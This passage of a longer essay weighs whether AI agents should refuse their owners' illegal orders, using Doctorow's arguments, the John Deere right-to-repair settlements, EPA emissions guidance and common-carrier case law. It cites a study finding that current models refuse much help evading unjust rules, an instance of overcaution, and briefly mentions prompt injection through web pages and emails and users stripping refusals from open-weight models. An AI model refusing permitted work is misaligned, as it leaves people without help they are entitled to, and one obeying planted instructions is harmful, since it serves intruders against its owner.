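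So the local-knowledge argument identifies a real problem, which mostly affects particular groups of people. None of these tests asked models to apply the law itself, and an agent built to follow the law might do better or worse. The figures support having agents refuse only when an order is clearly illegal, and perhaps having them accept an owner's word on facts they cannot check, with the owner held responsible if he lied. They do not justify obeying an order that would be unlawful even if the owner's account of the facts were true.

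### Whether a refusal can be hijacked

Doctorow's second argument is that a function built to overrule the owner is dangerous whoever it was meant to serve, because somebody else can take control of it. He cites Greece, where telephone equipment had a wiretapping function that the law did not require. In 2004 and 2005 an unknown person or agency switched it on, collected private communications from the highest levels of the country, and then switched it off. The Sony software had a related fault, because a computer that conceals one program from its owner can easily be used to hide others.

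This is a strong argument against hidden functions and remote control, but a much weaker one against refusals. Someone who hijacked a wiretap could listen to calls, whereas hijacking an agent's tendency to refuse would only let them make it refuse more. That could still do damage, for instance during a cyberattack, when defenders need help quickly. The provider's update channel is a greater danger, since an intruder there could change anything about the agent. But obedient agents need updates too, so this danger is not a reason to remove refusals.

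Obedience also creates a security problem. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, where an attacker can plant instructions that the agent may mistake for its owner's. Asif and colleagues include such attacks in their tests. A thief who steals the owner's password can give orders directly. In both cases, an agent that will do anything its owner asks is more useful to the intruder than one that refuses to transfer all the owner's money to a stranger. Schoen dealt with impostors by requiring the owner to be physically present at the machine, but there is no obvious equivalent for someone who gives orders to a hosted agent from a phone.

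Doctorow adds that locks do not work, because skilled people break them and then share the method. Users do remove refusals from open-weight models, which supports his point. But a safeguard that experts can defeat can still be worth having, because someone like a landlord angry about the rent may not take the time to retrain a language model.

### Who should answer for the decision

The third argument is about responsibility. Stallman's fraudster remains liable for fraud whatever software he uses, and many people would say a free society should treat adults this way, letting them decide and then holding them to account. Doctorow complains that companies install locks because they believe owners can't and shouldn't be trusted to set the rules for their own computers. That distrust is somewhat insulting, particularly to the great majority who never intended to commit a crime.

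Refusals could also weaken people's sense of responsibility. If an agent normally refuses illegal orders, its owner may come to assume that any order it carries out is legal, and may say so in court. The court need not accept this defense, but he may sincerely have believed it and so thought less about the order than he would have with an obedient tool.

Still, an owner can be fully responsible for an order that his agent refused, because refusal does not transfer the decision to anyone else. Proponents of the responsibility argument must show that he should have the agent's help until the law holds him to account, which is hard to justify when the order harms other people. Autonomy is a good reason to let someone risk his own money or health. But a landlord who decides that an illegal eviction is worth the fine also harms a tenant who never agreed to the risk. She spends the night in the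 dark, and compensation may reach her months later if she can afford to sue.

The argument is therefore strongest where an owner's choices mainly affect himself, or where the harm to others is slight and easy to repair. It weakens as the harm gets more serious and the victim has less say in it.

### Being able to break a bad law

Some laws deserve to be broken, and people have often improved the law by breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience. If agents came to do most of the work in offices or households and all of them refused to break the law, people would find it much harder to disobey bad governments as well as good ones. Doctorow imagines a government that requires publicly funded hearing implants to block "extremist" language, or one that admits only computers that allow undetectable surveillance.

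Current models handle unjust rules badly. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used another AI model to generate 1,290 requests for help in evading a rule. Most involved an indefensible rule, and the researchers removed any of these whose injustice would not be immediately obvious to a moderate, impartial person. One case involves a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Across eighteen versions of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4, the models failed to help with 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules. These failures include sympathetic answers that gave the user no practical help. The rate was still 59.6 per cent where helping required no independently dangerous knowledge. In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed but still declined to help.

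Grok 4, the most permissive model, helped with 58 per cent of the requests to evade bad rules and a third of the requests to evade good ones. Some of the other models distinguished slightly better between the two. Simply instructing models to refuse less would therefore have produced more help for everybody, including people evading rules that protect someone.

These figures overstate what a law-following agent would refuse. Only about a fifth of the bad rules in the test came from a government. The others came from sources such as employers, landlords, families, schools and clubs, and breaking a housing association's rule about flowerpots is not usually illegal. An agent that enforced only the central parts of criminal and tort law would have no reason to refuse many of these requests. But it would not help the journalist if her country had made her reporting a serious crime.

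A defender of refusal can reply that declining to help someone differs from preventing him from acting. A printer who turns down a pamphlet has not censored it, and the pamphleteer can find another printer or use a photocopier. This reply is good as long as such alternatives exist. Hardware companies made the same argument to Schoen, telling him that attestation was voluntary because owners could always decline to provide it. He answered that owners would be under enormous pressure to agree if every important website turned them away without it. Likewise, if every capable agent refused the same orders and the law forbade people to own any other kind, declining would differ little from preventing in practice. How free people are to break a bad law thus depends less on what any one agent does than on whether they can still use a different agent or manage without one.

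### Owners against users

One problem with the rule that computers should obey their owners is that people increasingly depend on computers that belong to someone else. Doctorow saw this problem before he wrote the rule down. In his 2012 talk, he asked what happens when devout parents pay for a child's hearing implant and want software that makes blasphemy inaudible, or when a lender can switch off the artificial legs of a borrower who has missed a payment. In 2006, a robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, trapped all the cars inside until the garage's owners paid a disputed software licence bill. Doctorow calls the leverage that owners have over users "total and terrifying".

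In 2011, Doctorow gave the best example of a computer that harms its user by obeying its owner. A school district near Philadelphia issued laptops to its pupils with software that let staff operate the cameras remotely, and it took thousands of photographs of the pupils at home, awake and asleep. Doctorow told the story as a warning about computers that betray people, but the district had bought the laptops, so they were obeying their owner.

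Doctorow suggested giving temporary users an override as well. A customer in an internet café could suspend the café's operating system, start her own from a memory stick, and leave no trace when she finished, so that neither she nor the owner could spy on the other. The idea doesn't extend easily to lifts, turnstiles or buses, which many people use for a minute each. He said he did not know how to solve the problem, but pointed out that the law already limits owners for the sake of users, for example by forbidding landlords to enter a tenant's home without notice.

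He was also unsure whether some owners should control their own machines. He opposed government locks on the software of self-driving cars, because he thought that criminals would break the locks and that safe cars should be able to cope with badly behaved ones. He called the case of aircraft and nuclear power stations "a much trickier one". Regulators will want the final say over what software runs there, and he thought this might do little harm elsewhere because those industries are already so heavily inspected. So even a hard-liner for obedience accepted that the danger to other people can sometimes outweigh the owner's control. Unlike reactors, AI agents are used by millions of people for ordinary purposes, but an agent that can act on other people's bank accounts and electricity supplies also affects people other than its owner.

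### What autonomy adds in the four orders

The farmer has the best claim to local knowledge. He knows which part has failed and that rain is due on Thursday. The legality of disabling the emissions control may depend on whether he is doing it as part of a repair. An agent should probably believe him if he says he is, because wrongly believing him would do other people little harm and he can be held responsible if he lies. But if he says that nothing is broken and he just wants more power, there is no doubt left for his knowledge to settle.

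The reader's main argument for unlocking the e-book is that the law is bad. Stallman would agree, since he considers making unauthorised copies of music legitimate. She can also find other help fairly easily, so a refusal causes her some delay and annoyance. That would change if her computer ran only certified agents, and Doctorow's arguments are strongest against that possibility.

In the landlord's case, the tenant's autonomy is at risk. He owns the electrical system and she depends on it, which puts her in the position of Doctorow's users. In his talk, Doctorow worried about a tower block that would shut down its lifts and heating over an unpaid licence fee. The landlord may know things the agent does not, such as that the flat is empty and an electrician needs the power off. But if his claim is false, someone would be left without light or heating, so the agent has good reason to seek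 confirmation before it takes his word.

None of the four arguments helps the forger. He has no special knowledge that would make the invoices genuine. Removing the refusal would not make his computer any safer. He can answer for the fraud afterwards, but his victims did not agree to go without their money until then. Hardly anyone thinks the law against fraud is a bad one.

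## Locked tractors and the right to repair

Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, spent years defending software that kept many farmers from finishing their own repairs. It argued, among other things, that owners with full access might break emissions law. In 2026 the farmers won most of the access they had asked for. A supporter of tool neutrality could cite this as a case where a manufacturer restricted its customers' property in the name of the law and had to back down. Whether the case supports the principle depends on exactly what the farmers won.

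### How a repair lock works

Together with five states, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere over these restrictions. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2025), small computers called electronic control units now run many functions that used to be mechanical, so a mechanic often needs special software as well as spanners.

A fault in the emissions system is a good example. Many diesel tractors clean their exhaust by selective catalytic reduction. The engine sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, and a catalyst turns nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, into nitrogen and water. If part of this system fails, events go roughly as follows:

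1. A control unit detects the fault and records a code.
2. If nobody fixes the fault, the software cuts the engine's power. Engineers call this "inducement", because it induces the operator to make the repair. Farmers call the result "limp mode".
3. A mechanic connects a software tool, reads the code and works out which part has failed.
4. He fits a new part. If it is electronic, he may also have to pair it with the tractor, which means loading software that makes the machine accept it.
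5. He uses the tool to clear the code and reset the inducement, and the engine returns to full power.

Deere supplied its full repair tool, Service ADVISOR, only to its dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could buy Customer Service ADVISOR, which the FTC described as an inferior version that lacked many key functions. A farmer could therefore find the fault, install the right part and still have to wait for a dealer's technician before the tractor would run properly.

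The loss of power and the dealer-only tool are different kinds of restriction. The loss of power pushes the owner to keep his emission controls working, as the law requires, while the dealer-only tool determines who can do the repair and so who gets paid for it.

Farmers lose the most from waiting for repairs at harvest, when a few days of rain can ruin a crop. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, estimated in 2023 that repair restrictions cost American farmers $3 billion a year in downtime and another $1.2 billion in higher repair bills. The downtime figure is only a rough guess, because it comes from a survey of a few dozen farmers. *EPA Issues New Right to Repair Guidance*, a report by the farm broadcaster RFD-TV, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that clearer repair rules could cut farms' operating costs by up to 10 per cent a year.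 That seems high, because repairs of every kind make up well under a tenth of what American farms spend.

### Copyright law and the tractor's software

Until 2016, a farmer who got around the lock himself risked breaking copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films and music, but copyright also covers the software in a tractor. The section also forbids selling tools made for bypassing such locks. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular uses from the ban on bypassing, but not from the ban on selling the tools.

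In 2015 campaigners asked for an exemption for vehicle repair. Deere opposed it, telling the Copyright Office that a buyer receives "an implied license for the life of the vehicle to operate the vehicle". On this view, the farmer owned the tractor's hardware but only had a license to use the code he needed to fix.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also opposed the exemption, because it expected some owners to use their access to increase emissions. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Campaigners pointed out that locks on engine software also keep out researchers who might catch a manufacturer breaking the law.

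The Librarian granted the exemption that October but delayed its start for a year. It allowed owners of cars, trucks and farm vehicles to bypass locks for diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification". A 2018 revision let them have someone else do the work, and a 2024 rule added access to the data that vehicles record. The exemption has never protected anyone who breaks emissions law. Since 2021 its text has included a warning that it is no defence to liability under other laws, including EPA's rules.

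The exemption let farmers break the lock, but selling them a tool to do so remained illegal, so it did little for those who could not write software. In Hohfeld's terms, copyright law gave farmers a privilege to break the lock but no claim to Deere's own tool, which most of them needed to finish a repair.

### The cases against Deere

The FTC tried to get them that tool through competition law. It alleged that only Deere had the information to build a full repair tool, and that Deere had reserved the tool for its dealers, giving them the whole market for repairs that required it. The dealers charged more than independent mechanics and almost always used Deere's own parts, so Deere profited too. The complaint quotes a Deere employee who thought the weaker tool would be too expensive for nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

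Deere (2025) denied breaking any law and said the FTC had taken such quotations out of context. CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them itself. Equipment World's *Deere to Settle “Right to Repair” Class Action Lawsuit for $99M* reports that Judge Iain Johnston refused to dismiss the FTC's case in June 2025. Two months later Deere launched Operations Center PRO Service, a new repair tool for customers.

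The two sides settled on July 8, 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Deere to offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair capabilities as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. These include clearing fault codes, programming new control units, resetting a tractor after an emissions shutdown, and using any AI-enhanced search of the repair manuals. Deere has until the end of 2026 to supply some items, such as a way to reprogram equipment offline. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, had voted against suing because settlement talks were already under way, but he supported the settlement.

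Deere admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to follow the order while waiting for Judge Johnston to approve it. At the end of July, the FTC's page, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, still listed the case as pending.

Farmers had brought their own suits in 2022, which the courts combined into a class action. Deere agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle it, again without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Johnston gave preliminary approval on May 18. Victoria's NewsBreak article *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers* reports that farmers have until December 31 to claim and that the court has postponed its final hearing. The class includes well over 200,000 farmers, so the fund comes to less than $500 each before legal fees. It compensates them for overcharges on dealers' labour, but not for parts, downtime or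 lost crops.

The farmers' own expert valued the whole settlement, including Deere's obligation to provide repair tools, at $393 million to $747 million. On that estimate, access to those tools is worth several times as much to farmers as the cash. The National Agricultural Law Center notes that this settlement and the FTC's operate independently, each for ten years.

Farmers therefore now have a claim against the manufacturer for a working tool, which ownership alone did not give them. This is the closest the dispute comes to supporting the stronger reading of "a right to tools that obey". But the FTC based its case on Deere's alleged monopoly, not on a general duty to make obedient products. Under the order, the access rules also do not require Deere to violate any law.

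### Emissions law as a reason for locks

The manufacturers' argument matters most here because it resembles the case for agents that refuse illegal orders. It goes like this:

1. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone, including an owner, to disable an engine's emission controls.
2. A full repair tool can disable them.
3. Some owners would use the tool for that.
4. So manufacturers should keep the tool out of owners' hands.

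The first premise is correct but incomplete. The federal regulation that applies to tractors, reproduced in eCFR's *What general actions does this regulation prohibit?*, forbids anyone to knowingly disable emission controls after a sale. Running an engine without the urea solution it needs counts as disabling them. The maximum civil penalty, in 2016 values that EPA may adjust for inflation, is $44,539 per engine for a manufacturer or dealer and $4,454 for anyone else. But the regulation allows people to disable the controls when they need to repair the engine, if they then restore it to proper functioning. It also allows them to modify the engine in "a temporary emergency" if they restore it as soon as possible.

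The third premise is hard to deny. The EPA estimated in 2020 that Americans had removed the emission controls from more than half a million diesel pickup trucks in about ten years. It did not publish a comparable figure for tractors, but farmers also have reasons to tamper, since the urea solution costs money and the controls break down.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow. The truck owners mostly used parts and software that other companies sell for defeating emission controls, so keeping the official repair tool from them would have made little difference. A dealer's technician can also misuse the tool. Dealers face larger fines and could lose their contracts with Deere, which is some reason to trust them more. But that is a stronger reason to check how people use the tool, or to offer one with fewer dangerous functions, than to send every honest farmer to a dealer.

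EPA rejected the argument in a letter to engine manufacturers dated January 30, 2026. In its *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), the agency interprets the Clean Air Act as allowing a mechanic to temporarily disable emission controls when a repair requires it, provided that the engine is back in its certified condition before it returns to service. The exception applies whether or not the tool is available to the general public.

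The letter also describes a suitable override, which should end automatically after the repair and return the engine to reduced power if the original fault is still there. EPA warned manufacturers against adding a switch that just turns off the inducement, unless they can show that the engine still meets emission standards or that people will use the switch only for repairs. EPA therefore took away the manufacturers' reason for withholding their tools, but in the same letter it rejected the permanent owner override that a believer in tool neutrality would want.

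When EPA (2026) announced the letter in February, it said that manufacturers could no longer use the Clean Air Act to justify limiting access to repair tools. It also said that the restrictions had led many farmers to choose older machines without modern emission controls, because they could fix those themselves. If so, the locks that manufacturers defended as protecting the air were also causing some pollution. EPA did not say how many farmers had chosen older machines for this reason.

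People in the industry disagreed about how much had changed. Western Ag Network's *EPA Guidance Allows Farmers, Independent Shops to Repair Equipment Emissions* (2026) concluded that EPA had removed the companies' stated reason for the restrictions. AEM's *Equipment Manufacturers Respond to EPA Guidance on Emission System Repairs* (2026), a statement from the manufacturers' trade association, welcomed an end to "longstanding ambiguity". Leaders of an equipment dealers' association told Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, that the letter confirmed what the industry had always said, that farmers may repair their machines but not modify them. These readings are largely compatible, since owners' legal duties stayed the same while manufacturers lost an excuse for restricting repairs.

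It is harder to tell whether Deere ever believed its environmental excuse. The FTC quoted a Deere dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation", and an employee who described the Clean Air Act as the company's strategy against such laws. It also alleged that Deere employees knew EPA wanted owners to have the same emissions repair tools as dealers. If the quotations are fair, this is strong evidence of a pretext, but Deere disputes that they are, and no court has decided the question. In Deere's favour, it asked EPA in June 2025 for guidance confirming that temporary overrides were legal, though the FTC had sued it almost five months earlier.

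The government has since become more lenient in other ways. In August 2025 EPA urged manufacturers to revise their software so that a problem with the urea system would not suddenly shut down a vehicle or tractor. *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the Justice Department told prosecutors in January 2026 to drop criminal charges for tampering. President Trump ordered more guidance in June, and EPA (2026) responded on July 1 with a letter that allows temporary overrides for repairs to cars and trucks too, but repeats that the law forbids tampering "by any person, including owners". *Freedom to Fix* concludes that the June and July statements added little to existing policy.

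### What repair laws leave out

Most repair statutes make the same distinction between repair and unlawful modification. Colorado passed the first American repair law for farm equipment in 2023. Since the start of 2024, the law has required manufacturers to give owners and independent mechanics the parts, software, tools and manuals they need, but it does not authorise owners or mechanics to take equipment permanently out of compliance with emissions or safety law. Most of the broader state electronics laws, such as New York's and Minnesota's, exclude farm equipment. Oregon's 2024 law restricts parts pairing in consumer electronics.

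The European Union's repair directive, which member states had to apply from July 31, 2026, requires manufacturers of certain household products, such as washing machines and phones, to repair them for consumers at a reasonable price. It also bars those manufacturers from using software or hardware to obstruct repairs, unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify doing so. The directive does not cover tractors.

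These laws give an owner access to parts and information and, in some cases, relief from locks that obstruct lawful repairs. They leave emissions and safety law in force, and none of them entitles the owner to a machine that will do anything he wants.

### Which locks the movement opposes

The leading figures in the movement have mostly asked for the same thing. In January 2025 Khan, who chaired the FTC when it sued Deere, listed "unjustified software locks" among the practices that obstruct repair, which implies that some locks are justified. Farmers complained mainly about cost, delay and dependence on dealers, and few publicly demanded a right to pollute. Some owners would still welcome that right, and campaigners such as Doctorow want people to control their computers for reasons well beyond repair. His argument needs separate support, because the repair laws and settlements do not adopt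 it.

The movement's success therefore gives "no refusal" little support. A tractor that goes into limp mode, losing power because its emission controls have failed, is one of the closest existing things to a machine that refuses its owner's orders on legal grounds. Farmers dislike limp mode, and EPA has asked manufacturers to make it less abrupt, but neither the FTC order nor the Colorado law eliminates it. The order lets an owner reset it "in connection with or following equipment repair", and under EPA's letter the loss of power should return if the fault is still there.

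The dispute supports "no outside control" more strongly, at least where the outside party profits from the control. A useful test is whether a lock permits less than the legal rule that supposedly justifies it. The law allowed farmers to override emission controls during a repair, but the dealer-only tool stopped many of them from doing so, and it did not prevent dealers from tampering. A lock that blocks lawful repairs but doesn't restrict the manufacturer's own dealers is probably there to protect the dealers' business.

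An AI agent's refusals could fail the same test. Suppose an equipment maker supplied a repair agent that refused to pair another company's parts and cited safety law. If the law allowed those parts, the farmer would have the same complaint as before. A provider might also make its agent refuse too much because it feared lawsuits, without seeking to profit from the refusals. Either way, the company would be deciding what the law forbids and would have an incentive to read it broadly. Manufacturers relied on a broad reading of the Clean Air Act for years before the EPA publicly corrected them in 2026.

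This is the best argument that defenders of tool neutrality can take from the repair movement. It supports outside checks on refusals, such as published rules and a quick way to appeal, but it does not justify removing refusals that match the law.

### The farmer's order in full

The first sample order was to disable a tractor's emissions control to finish a harvest. Suppose an exhaust sensor fails on Tuesday, the tractor goes into limp mode, and rain is due on Thursday. The farmer has an AI agent that can operate the repair software. Whether his order is legal depends on what he plans to do next.

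If he has a replacement sensor in the barn, he needs an override only while he fits and tests it, which both the Clean Air Act and the regulation allow. The agent should help him, because refusing would repeat the manufacturers' mistake at the worst time of year. It hardly has to rely on his word, since it can read the fault code to see whether the sensor has failed, start an override that ends automatically, and check afterwards that the fault has gone. If he lied about the repair, the engine goes back to reduced power.

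The case is harder if the new sensor won't arrive until Monday and the farmer wants to harvest before then with the control disabled. The exception for temporary emergencies might cover him, since he plans to restore the control as soon as he can. But EPA reads the exceptions together as requiring the engine to be back in its certified condition before it returns to service. A separate EPA rule, on emergency overrides that manufacturers build into engines, defines an emergency as a significant risk to human life. That definition does not govern this exception, but it suggests that EPA might not count a threatened crop as an emergency.

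An agent should first look for a legal alternative, such as a dealer with the part in stock or a tractor for hire. If there is none, it should tell the farmer that the override may be illegal and what the fine could be. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents may run some legal risk when the law is uncertain. The likely harm is a few days of dirtier exhaust, and the farmer can be held responsible for it afterwards. So the agent can reasonably leave the decision to him, as long as it restores the control when the sensor arrives. A neutral tool would also carry out the order, but it would not warn him about the fine or make sure that anyone restored the control.

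Finally, the farmer may have nothing to repair and want to remove the emissions control permanently, to get more power or to stop buying the urea solution. That is clearly illegal whether or not the Justice Department brings criminal charges, because the civil prohibition remains. No repair law entitles him to do it, and an agent that refuses has not obstructed a repair.

Whether every agent should have to refuse is less clear. The rule is far from the parts of criminal and tort law that matter most to O'Keefe and colleagues, and one tractor does little damage. But an agent's provider sets policy for every farm that uses the agent, and, as with the pickup trucks, small violations add up quickly. The provider also faces legal risk of its own. The regulation forbids knowingly making or selling a component that defeats emission controls, and anyone who causes another person to commit a violation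 commits it too. If the agent writes software that removes the control, EPA could argue that the provider has done one or the other. The provider therefore has good reason to build in this refusal, but the harm from a single tractor would be a weak basis for a law requiring it.

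## Common carriers and sellers of ordinary tools

Two areas of law might support the view that a company supplying an AI agent need not concern itself with what its customers do. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve everyone on equal terms and generally may not turn someone away because it dislikes his plans. A seller of ordinary goods may turn away almost anyone, but it is rarely liable for crimes that buyers commit with what it sold. The law on sellers therefore only excuses a company whose agent does not refuse illegal orders. A defender of tool neutrality needs the law of carriers, because only a duty to serve would make a refusal wrong.

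### The duty to serve all comers

English judges placed this duty on innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers of goods long before anyone had a telephone. An innkeeper with a free room had to give it to any traveller who could pay. American courts and legislatures later extended the duty to railways, telegraph and telephone companies, and suppliers of gas and electricity. Lawyers usually justify it on one or more of these grounds:

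- Holding out: a business that invites the whole public to use it may not withdraw the invitation from one person it dislikes.
- Market power: a town may have only one railway, so a traveller whom it turns away has no other way to go.
- Public franchise: a telephone company strings its wires along public streets, and owes the public service in return.

Companies have often argued that they are not carriers or utilities. In a California case on FindLaw, one side cited decisions going back to 1912 to argue that the state may regulate a business as a utility only if the business has dedicated its property to public use.

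None of the three grounds implies that a carrier must knowingly help with a crime. Even the old innkeepers could turn away a guest who came to do illegal business. It is harder to say what a carrier may do when it only suspects a crime.

### A telephone company that suspected its customer

In November 1939 Russell Brophy and his partner, who sold horse-racing news in Los Angeles, ordered more than a hundred telephone lines for their office. Earl Warren, then California's Attorney General, wrote to the telephone company that the partners were supplying illegal bookmakers, and asked it to disconnect the partners' lines. The company gave them a few days' notice that it would. They sued to keep the lines, and Brophy swore that he had no arrangements with bookmakers. The partners soon dropped the lawsuit, but a jury convicted Brophy of committing perjury in it.

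A lie under oath is perjury only if it could affect the outcome of the case. The judges in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Brophy* (1942) therefore had to decide whether the company could have disconnected Brophy for supplying bookmakers. Two of the three held that it could not, and they reversed the conviction. Warren had no authority to order a disconnection, and his accusation did not give the company grounds to disconnect Brophy on its own initiative. The majority wrote that carriers are "not the censors of public or private morals", and that the law neither authorises nor requires them to investigate their customers. A railway may not refuse a passenger because its staff think he is on his way to place an illegal bet.

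The court's language strongly supports tool neutrality, but its decision is narrower. The court considered Brophy's own business lawful because telling people about horse races was not a crime. The offenders were the bookmakers who used the news. The judges also quoted, without criticism, a rule that let the company disconnect a subscriber if the law prohibited his use of the service. They stopped the company from acting on a suspicion about third parties, but did not say it had to keep serving a customer whose own use was illegal.

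Courts elsewhere stated that limit more bluntly. In *Plotnick v. Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission*, a telephone company refused to provide service it had reason to believe would spread gambling information, and the court held that the company's duty to the public covered only lawful service. In *Shillitani v. Valentine* (1945), a New York court said that a telephone company need not serve an illegal business but cannot refuse someone on mere suspicion.

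### Cutting off service on official notice

A few years after Brophy won, California's utility regulator ordered telephone companies to cut off any subscriber whom a law enforcement official accused in writing of using a line illegally. Edgar Sokol ran a club that sent racing tips to members for five dollars in dues. Giving tips was legal, as all sides later conceded. The San Francisco police chief wrote to the telephone company about Sokol on October 11, 1961, and it disconnected him on the 13th. The regulator restored his lines after two weeks and eventually found too little evidence against him, but the disconnection had already destroyed his business.

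In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the California Supreme Court struck down the rule. It held that the police must first convince an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause, much as they would to get a search warrant, and that the subscriber must get a prompt chance to contest the accusation. Sokol had also argued that the company should have investigated the charge itself. The court rejected this because it would give a private corporation the work of both the police and the courts. The court repeated this minimum standard for police and subscribers twelve years later in *Goldin v. Public Utilities Commission*.

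Congress made a similar arrangement for gambling in 1961. Section 1084(d) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011) requires a carrier to end a customer's service, after reasonable notice to the customer, if a law enforcement agency notifies the carrier in writing that the customer is using its lines to send or receive illegal gambling information across state or national borders. Nobody can sue or punish the carrier for complying, but the customer may ask a court to restore the service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois upheld the provision against a constitutional challenge in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co* (1963).

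Carriers do stop serving lawbreakers, but public officials make the decision. As under tool neutrality, the legal system judges the user's conduct. But officials can act earlier than tool neutrality allows, by having the service withdrawn instead of waiting to punish the user afterwards.

The court's worry about private companies acting as police applies to AI providers that close accounts. A mistaken ban could ruin someone whose business depends on an agent, so the provider should give a reason and hear an appeal quickly. The worry applies much less to an agent that refuses a single order. A telephone company would have had to investigate Sokol to learn what his calls were for, but an agent told to forge an invoice can see the purpose from the order itself. The customer can also still use the agent for everything else, while Sokol lost his telephones altogether.

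For a time, American internet providers had a similar duty under net-neutrality rules. The Federal Communications Commission's 2015 rules barred them from blocking lawful content, applications and services, but did not protect unlawful traffic. The Commission repealed those rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the Commission had no power to regulate broadband as a carrier service. California and some other states still have their own net-neutrality rules.

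### Sellers of things that criminals also use

The law requires less of sellers. The judges in Brophy's case cited an earlier decision about a merchant who sold sugar knowing that the buyer would use it to make illegal whiskey. The merchant could still sue for the price, as long as the whiskey was not part of the bargain.

The best-known modern rule comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a principle from patent law that a company may sell an ordinary article of commerce even if some buyers will infringe with it. Under the Court's test, the recorder only had to be capable of substantial non-infringing uses. It met that test because most owners recorded a programme to watch once at a more convenient time, which the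 Court considered fair use.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a company is liable for its users' copyright infringement if it distributes a product to promote infringement, as shown by its words or other active steps, even if the product also has lawful uses. Grokster's free file-sharing software had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to share copyrighted music and films. The company had courted former users of Napster, a service that courts had shut down for infringement, and it earned more from advertising as people shared more. The Court treated Grokster's failure to develop a filter as further evidence of intent, but said that this failure would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

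Three later decisions made it harder to hold a business responsible for its customers:

- In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the Islamic State use their services. The Court held that the companies had not aided the attack by failing to remove its supporters, and compared them to providers of mobile phones and email.
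- In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers who sold to traffickers, and of failing to make serial numbers harder to remove. The Court held that Mexico had alleged indifference to crime, which is not the same as taking part in it.
- In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers despite more than 160,000 notices of infringement, a figure given in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

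All nine justices ruled for Cox, which the record companies had accused of failing to "adequately police" its customers, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) puts it. Seven justices held that a company is not liable merely for knowing that its users infringe copyright. It is liable only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, on the ground that it lacked the necessary intent, but according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026), they thought the majority had narrowed liability needlessly.

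These decisions would help a provider whose customers misuse a general-purpose agent. They would help less if the provider advertised the agent as one that would forge anything, since Grokster lost its case for doing something close to that. There are other limits. In 1943 the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. The recent cases concern copyright and aiding other people's wrongs, while claims about negligence and defective products follow different rules. And all of these cases involve businesses that supplied something and left the customer to commit the offence, which may not describe an agent that writes the forged invoice itself.

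### Free not to police

A company that is not liable for ignoring misuse is still allowed to prevent it. In Hohfeld's terms, the Court gave Cox a privilege to keep its subscribers connected without giving them a claim to stay connected. Cox may disconnect people who share music illegally if its contract with them allows it. Twitter could have removed every supporter of the Islamic State without violating their legal rights, and a gun maker may stop supplying a dealer it distrusts. The sellers' cases therefore do not support "no refusal", though they weaken one reason for building refusals in. If providers will rarely be liable for obedient agents, advocates of law-following AI have to rely more on new statutes or on providers' own choices.

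DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, chose to stop its drones from refusing to enter restricted areas. For about a decade they would not fly near places such as major airports unless the owner had DJI unlock the area. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It explained that aviation rules make the pilot responsible for where he flies, and that a similar change in Europe had shown no sign of increasing risk. The Federal Aviation Administration had never required the blocks. Since 2023 it has required most drones to broadcast their identity and position, which makes offenders easier to find.

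DJI put tool neutrality into practice by replacing a refusal to fly with a warning and leaving the law to deal with anyone who ignores it. The old system had also inconvenienced police, firefighters and other pilots who had permission to fly but still had to ask DJI to unlock their drones, much as a repair lock blocks lawful repairs. But critics, including a former head of DJI's policy work, thought the change would make accidents more likely. Days before the announcement, a small drone had punched a hole in the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires.

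DJI's reasons apply only partly to AI agents. A drone cannot detect whether its pilot has permission, so a block stops lawful and unlawful flights alike. An agent can ask whether its user has permission, and some orders are illegal regardless of the answer. Identification also helps only if the authorities can connect the act to the person, and a forger may use an agent because it makes that connection harder to establish. In any case, DJI was free to keep or remove the blocks, and its customers had no legal right to either outcome.

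### Whether AI providers should be carriers

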